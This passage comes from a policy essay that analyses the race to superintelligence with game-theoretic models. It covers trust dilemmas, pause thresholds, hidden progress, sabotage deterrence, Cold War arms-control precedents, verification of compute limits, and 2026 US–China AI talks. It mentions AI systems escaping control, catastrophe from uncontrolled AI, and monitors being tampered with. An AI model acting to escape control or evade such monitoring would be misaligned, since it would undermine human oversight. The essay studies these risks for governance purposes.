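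Trust is harder with more rivals. Suppose a side will hold back only if it is at least 44% sure that nobody else is racing, and it thinks each rival is 80% likely to hold back. It would hold back if it had one rival, but with four who decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41%, which is below the threshold. The calculation is rough, because the payoffs would change too, and a rival that is years behind may not matter. But it suggests that two governments would reach an agreement more easily if each could guarantee that its own companies would hold back.

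The payoffs also depend on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If each racer instead has an independent 20% chance of causing one, a joint race has a 36% chance of ending in catastrophe and is worth −3.24 to each side, which is worse than the −2.60 from holding back while the rival races. When the risks are independent and each exceeds about 11%, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. But if both sides would make the same mistake, a second racer adds less risk, and the game stays closer to a stag hunt.

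### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach the same view of the game without estimating the risk. They start from what supporters of racing believe, that superintelligence would let the first state to build it defeat all the others. If so, an uncontrolled system would be at least as dangerous as a hostile superpower. The very rapid improvement needed for such an advantage would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, and a rival might attack before it loses. Given these dangers, a well-informed government should prefer that nobody builds the system.

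Katzke and Futerman admit that a government concerned only with survival might still race. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would lead to either lost control or Chinese domination, and it considers both as bad as extinction. On these figures, building is safer. But restraint would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

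They go on to argue that verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement, could be "far from perfect", because the better joint restraint is than a joint race, the less trust a government needs. They are right that this lowers the trust needed. But they also assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, which raises it, because the belief that makes a race so dangerous also makes misplaced trust very harmful. In their own example, the United States has to be more than 90% sure that China will hold back.

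*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model in which exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so governments can choose only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both governments tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. As in the previous paper, the outcome depends on how leaders weigh the danger against the prize, and the two papers differ mainly about which is larger.

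### When a pause holds between unequal rivals

Roussel and colleagues work out how bad catastrophe has to be, compared with a safe win, before each of two states prefers to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Their formulas give the following thresholds if the winner takes everything and luck plays a modest part.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
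|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | Catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good | 8.9 times |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | 1.4 times |
| The laggard behind that leader | 3.6 times | 16.4 times |

If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, racing is the only equilibrium for equal states. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by doing what the other does. Above 8.9, each does best by pausing, whatever the other does. A state that counts defeat as 0 and catastrophe as −9, which gave an L of 0.9 in the earlier calculations, is just above 8.9.

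When the lead is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, the leader still pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause too. The two states then don't need to trust each other, whereas equal states with the same fears might race. This is a reason to value a long lead even if the leader doesn't use it to impose terms on anyone.

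Sharing the prize also helps. If the loser keeps 30% of it, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9.

These results do not quite show that a ban on superintelligence would hold. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, but does so safely, so pausing is closer to developing with full precautions than to stopping. A state that thought a halt would deprive it of the technology for decades would be giving up more than a state that pauses in the model. Both states in the model also have the same view of the danger and choose only once. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

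Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share test results. But governments give up little by signing a declaration, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

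### Keeping pace with safety

Real developers can watch each other and change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can do the same. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) stays the same or grows as the gap widens. If the firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

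Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as the constant hazard that would leave the value of racing unchanged, and they find three regions.

| Hazard of racing | Equilibrium when the firms start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
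| Above (1 − g)a | Keeping pace with safety, but not permanent racing |

The limits depend on how the hazard compares with the growth that a firm gives up. When both firms slow to the speed of safety, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's, so its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(a − b). If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer the race. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)a, so the hazard must be larger to make slowing down worthwhile. In the middle region, the firms are in a stag hunt, where each slows down only if it expects the other to do the same.

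With a at 2, b at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. One example in the paper sets the hazard at 0.9. A firm with a small lead, facing a rival that will race regardless, earns 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by keeping to the pace of safety until the rival catches up. The firm therefore races, although doing so earns it only 1.5% more.

In the cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing, and the leader at some point holds back and lets it catch up. Both then go only as fast as safety allows. A leader that wants a joint slowdown may therefore have to give up its lead, which would be much harder for a national government than for a company with two close domestic competitors.

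If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the firms keep racing even though they would have cooperated earlier, because they would be in danger throughout a long wait for safety. This counts against planning to race now and slow down at the most dangerous stage.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up little growth. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could tempt states into using a system they had been afraid to deploy. The results differ because firms in the newer model can follow safety as it advances, instead of choosing when to gamble. But when the hazard grows steadily with the gap, even very fast safety progress does not remove the racing equilibrium, so the firms still have to expect restraint from each other.

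The firms here care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the people it would kill, they would slow down at a lower hazard. But they can see exactly where the safety threshold is, which no AI developer can do. Two AI companies that disagree about the threshold could each believe the other was cheating.

### Hidden progress

Companies often have models that outsiders haven't seen, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A firm that breaks a joint slowdown can race unseen for the whole delay. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the firm has a lead the rival can't close.

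The length of the delay matters only when the hazard is in a middle range, where joint restraint survives if the delay is short enough. Below that range restraint fails whatever the delay, and above it restraint holds. Within the range, rivals who fear a greater hazard can tolerate more secrecy. With the same values as before and a hazard that is constant beyond the threshold, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long.

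Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them and report on unreleased models. A company gains from doing this even if it doesn't intend to cheat, because its rivals no longer have to race in case it does. The secrecy a government would impose to protect a national AI project would have the opposite effect.

### When one side thinks the risk is small

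All these models assume that the rivals agree about the danger. Suppose instead that one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%, and that both value the outcomes as in the earlier table. The confident government gains 0.50 by racing alone, so it will race even if it completely trusts its rival to hold back. The cautious government can foresee this and races too, because it prefers a joint race (−1.80) to holding back alone (−2.60). The cautious government did not want this race, but promises of good faith will not prevent it.

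Talk of a race can also lead a cautious government to start one by making it wrongly think its rival is confident.

The confident government might still hold back if its rival would notice a race and join it. Racing would then leave it with −0.45 instead of 0.50. If its rival could always catch up in time to make the race even, it would do better to hold back unless it had at least a 47% chance of finishing unnoticed. Restraint is therefore possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if rivals can watch and respond. But a government that puts the risk at only 1% would race if it had more than a 9% chance of escaping notice, so a rival needs better monitoring to deter a government that fears the technology less.

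The alternative is to change the confident government's mind about the risk. Raising its estimate from 5% to 12% would turn its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A warning from the rival will not do that, since a laggard has an obvious interest in frightening the leader. An experiment that the government's own scientists can repeat has a better chance. A careful developer could therefore gain more from sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour than from the small advantage that secrecy might give it.

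The level of risk at which restraint is in a rival's own interest depends on what the person deciding stands to gain or lose. Some leaders may be confident about the risk and also have unusual reasons to value winning. For example, an elderly ruler or executive who hopes AI will cure ageing in time to save him could accept a risk that most of his compatriots would refuse.

### Deterring a race with sabotage

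A government that doesn't fear AI may still fear its rivals, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to rely on that fear. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project. They could secretly interfere with training runs, openly attack the project's computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work.

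In the example, the confident government expects 0.50 from racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage restores the joint pause and also ruins equipment, which lowers the government's payoff by another 0.50. The threat of sabotage then deters the government from racing if sabotage works more than half the time. If the damage lowers its payoff by only 0.10, sabotage has to work more than five times in six.

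*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what such a threat requires. The rival has to know which activities will provoke an attack. The threatening state has to be able to monitor those activities, and it needs the means and the will to carry out the threat. Security at the AI projects has to be good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. This last requirement is awkward because a developer that protects its weights against the most capable states would probably make sabotage harder too.

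The threat is more credible the less likely sabotage is to lead to war. Suppose sabotage is sure to work and a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The cautious government, which expects −1.80 from a joint race, would choose sabotage if the chance of war was below 20%. If it had fallen too far behind to race, it would accept a chance of up to 29%. The threat is therefore believable, but depending on it would be dangerous because the government would carry it out even at a substantial risk of war.

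*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides down. But it warns that AI may improve surveillance and defences until covert sabotage is impossible, which would leave states with only missiles to threaten each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China and finds that, in a single round, both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most growth. The possibility of decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment.

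In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that threatening to attack a rival's AI sites would work. He argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence has no obvious point at which to attack, and a state that reached it first might be able to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with Cold War deterrence is backwards, because that deterrence was stable when each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

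He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on those projects, and protect their own data centres and wider societies against attack. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall far behind. This plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one side can suddenly dominate. He accepts that leaders who expected such a moment might be tempted to strike. If no such moment comes, there is also less to gain from winning the race, but if he is wrong, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it was most needed.

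Under both Hendrycks and colleagues' plan and Mazarr's, each government has to be able to find out what the other is building. Governments need good intelligence to know when to carry out a threat under the first plan, and to prevent a false alarm under the second.

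## What happened when weapons powers held back

During the Cold War, American leaders considered or tried restraint with hydrogen bombs, biological weapons and nuclear tests. The Soviet Union's behavior each time helps test the race argument's fourth premise, that one side's restraint will not bring about the other's.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, Edward Teller and others called for a crash programme to build one. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice.

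In October all eight members at the meeting advised against a crash programme, although they thought such a programme had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Six of them said the United States should never build it, because its main use would be to kill civilians. They hoped to set an example, but their case did not depend on the Soviet Union following it. They argued that if the Soviet Union ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

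The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. A country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and the United States could probably detect the test. It could then respond with the atomic bombs it already had.

President Truman met three senior advisers about the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided within minutes to go ahead. Nobody had proposed to Moscow a pledge not to build it.

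Truman's decision may have hurried the Soviet programme, but it did not start it. Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons since the mid-1940s, with some help from the spy Klaus Fuchs. In 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of a workable design for a fairly small one. Less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build that design.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which yielded about 10 megatons, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's design, which yielded 0.4 megatons, in August 1953, and a bomb of the more powerful American type in November 1955.

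McGeorge Bundy, who later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought Washington had missed a chance. In 1952 he had worked for a government panel, also led by Oppenheimer, that suggested postponing the first American test and seeking a ban on such tests. But Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity and carried on regardless.

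The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held off on building a hydrogen bomb. Two weeks after testing its first one, the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb of half a megaton, more powerful than the bomb the Soviet Union tested nine months later. York argued that with such bombs in its arsenal, the country could have waited for a Soviet test before building a hydrogen bomb, with little risk in the meantime. But York knew how long the Soviet Union had taken, which Truman did not know when he made the decision.

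York and Sakharov could both be right. Stalin probably would not have stopped, so the fourth premise was probably true in 1950. But that was a weak reason to hurry if the United States could safely let him go first.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much military use, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

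The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that a double agent had fed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to be developing medicines and vaccines.

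On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but Western experts disagreed about the evidence for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up the weapons, at first found the meat explanation plausible. When his team was able to visit Sverdlovsk in the early 1990s, it found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory on the day the spores escaped.

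By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments had gone almost two decades without proof of an enormous violation, even though a leak had killed dozens of people.

The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little from its biological weapons programme. The programme did not cancel the American nuclear deterrent, and Moscow never found a way to use it to win concessions. Giving up its own biological weapons probably did not make the United States less safe. The Soviet cheating still did harm, first to the people of Sverdlovsk, and the harm could have been far worse if one of the contagious diseases the Soviet Union was working on had escaped.

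### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests alarmed people around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions as small as about five kilotons.

The physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off an underground explosion in a huge cavern could make the shock look hundreds of times weaker. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

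Meanwhile the moratorium had collapsed. It had become an informal understanding at the end of 1959, when President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing that autumn. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and tested a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

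The Soviet tests were easy to detect, but the Americans had largely missed the preparations for them. The United States began testing underground within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. During the moratorium, in 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory had secretly run about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which Eisenhower had decided were too small to count as tests.

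In July 1963, negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, so the dispute over inspections no longer mattered. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. Neither superpower held another atmospheric test, although both later exploded more bombs underground than they had tested in all the years before the treaty.

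| Restraint | Could rivals see cheating? | What could a cheat gain? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hydrogen bomb (1949–50) | They could see a test but not research | A few years' lead over a country with many atomic bombs | Washington never proposed it, and both sides built the bomb |
| No biological weapons (from 1969) | Hardly at all | Little, against a nuclear power | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |
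| No nuclear tests (1958–61) | They could see large tests but not preparations | Some months' head start in testing | It lasted almost three years |
| No tests except underground (from 1963) | Yes | Little, since underground tests were allowed | It lasted |

A state can safely give up a weapon without verification if a rival would gain little by cheating, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969. If a rival could gain a lot, the state needs to detect cheating soon enough to respond. In 1961 the United States detected the Soviet nuclear tests at once, but it took months to resume its own atmospheric tests because it had not prepared. Supporters of racing think the prize in AI is enormous. If they are right, a government can't rely on unverified restraint like Nixon's and has to consider what cheating it could detect and how quickly it could respond.

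### What inspectors could check

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an agreement that governments could use to restrain AI. States would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that other states can monitor, and track new chips as factories make them.

Such an agreement is possible because a big training run is harder to hide than a biological laboratory. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all of the best chips.

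| What an agreement might cover | How well rivals could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Fairly well | Production could spread to more factories |
| Chips already sold | Less well | Smuggling, stockpiles and military sites |
| Large training runs | Fairly well, with monitors in data centres | Someone might tamper with the monitors |
| Research into better methods | Poorly | It needs few people and may be secret |
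| Deletion of a finished model | Hardly at all | Copies are small and easy to hide |

If governments did not trust the monitors, they could cut power to the chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but nobody could then use existing AI models on those chips.

A finished model is a much harder problem. It can run on a few chips, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett therefore wants any agreement to prevent anyone from training such models. He includes models that could automate AI research, even if harmless in themselves, because their owner could use them to develop something worse.

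Better training methods would also weaken the agreement. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the higher rate, and inspectors would be unlikely to find so few. Barnett thinks any pause of more than a few months would need some limits on research as well. Inspectors could interview leading researchers regularly, and so few people can do frontier research that a secret project might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But states that refuse to let inspectors into their military data centres would probably keep them out of secret research programmes too.

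### Why time to respond runs out

Even if inspectors catch a cheat, they might do so too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how much time a country would have and finds that it shrinks the longer a pause lasts.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stops. The follower needs more than six months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

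time to catch up = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the progress it gets from the leader divided by the progress it makes itself, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower copies almost nothing, it catches up in six months. If it gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader, u is about 4 and it takes twice as long. Gan uses a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, both taken from the AI Futures Project.

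If both countries agree to pause and monitor each other, neither gains on the other, but both keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months.

Monitoring has to make cheating a bad bet. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts and both are back in the race. With p as the chance of being caught in time, a country keeps the agreement when

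2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

so p has to be at least 32%. When the follower has less time to hide, inspectors need to find cheating at a faster rate to reach that 32%, and faster monitoring costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it won't pay more than that.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country |
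|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries can't agree to pay for enough monitoring, and the pause breaks down.

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If the two countries match their safety research and verify it, the agreement is extended to month 25.5 because a safer outcome makes cooperation more valuable. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement ends earlier, in month 10.9. If restarting took as long as the American return to atmospheric testing in 1961–62, the agreement in this example could not begin.

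The pause is also harder to keep between near equals. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, and at Gan's main figure for the cost of monitoring, the two could never agree to pause. If China's chip supply catches up with America's, an agreement that is possible now may become impossible.

These dates come from invented payoffs and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control. He also counts the leader as beaten once the follower overtakes it, but in his simulation the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage of AI first. The dates therefore matter only if the follower's temporary lead is dangerous in itself.

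A 32% chance of catching a cheat may be enough to deter a government that weighs its choices as the model assumes, but few governments would feel safe with it. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than the agreement is worth to it.

Gan's threat to restart can also fail for the opposite reason, that a race is too dangerous to join. In his main AI scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting, and the rival would know it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much.

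In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so it would stay the same if the two countries also agreed to stop adding chips. That agreement would be much more expensive, since the same chips serve paying customers, but chip production is one of the things inspectors can check best. Hidden improvements in training methods could still shorten the time.

### Proposals to slow down

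Several people at the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in 2026. Alex Zhao, the OpenAI researcher who compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, made the call in a comment for the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei proposed in his September essay that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This is the least demanding of the three steps, but it would give companies less reason to race out of fear that rivals are hiding progress.

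The AI Futures Project's Plan A is far more ambitious. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, they pause development until 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open.

A five-year pause would last about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, matched safety research or a limit on new chips. The pause would also come at a difficult moment. A model as good as the top human experts could automate AI research, and Barnett thinks preventing such a model from being built would be far easier than controlling every machine that could run it. Supporters of the plan can reply that governments are unlikely to accept a much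 earlier pause, before they have seen what AI can do.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but his officials were already discussing the risks with China, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The two governments had held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. In September 2026 they began a new dialogue, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet again by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental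 dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing is willing to continue but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

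Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The next day he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but notes that he gave no details.

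Bessent named one definite result, saying the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

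The promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine recommended. Breaking it could also bring an advantage, since the side that lets its machines decide may act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has been trying to use AI to act faster. The incident channel requires less of both sides, since neither loses much by warning the other about an AI system that has escaped control. A prompt warning could also keep an accident from looking like an attack.

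The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. There seems to be no public account of it, so it is uncertain whether it took place. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country can see when the other releases a model, so it could at least ask for the test results, though it would still not know which models the other was using in secret.
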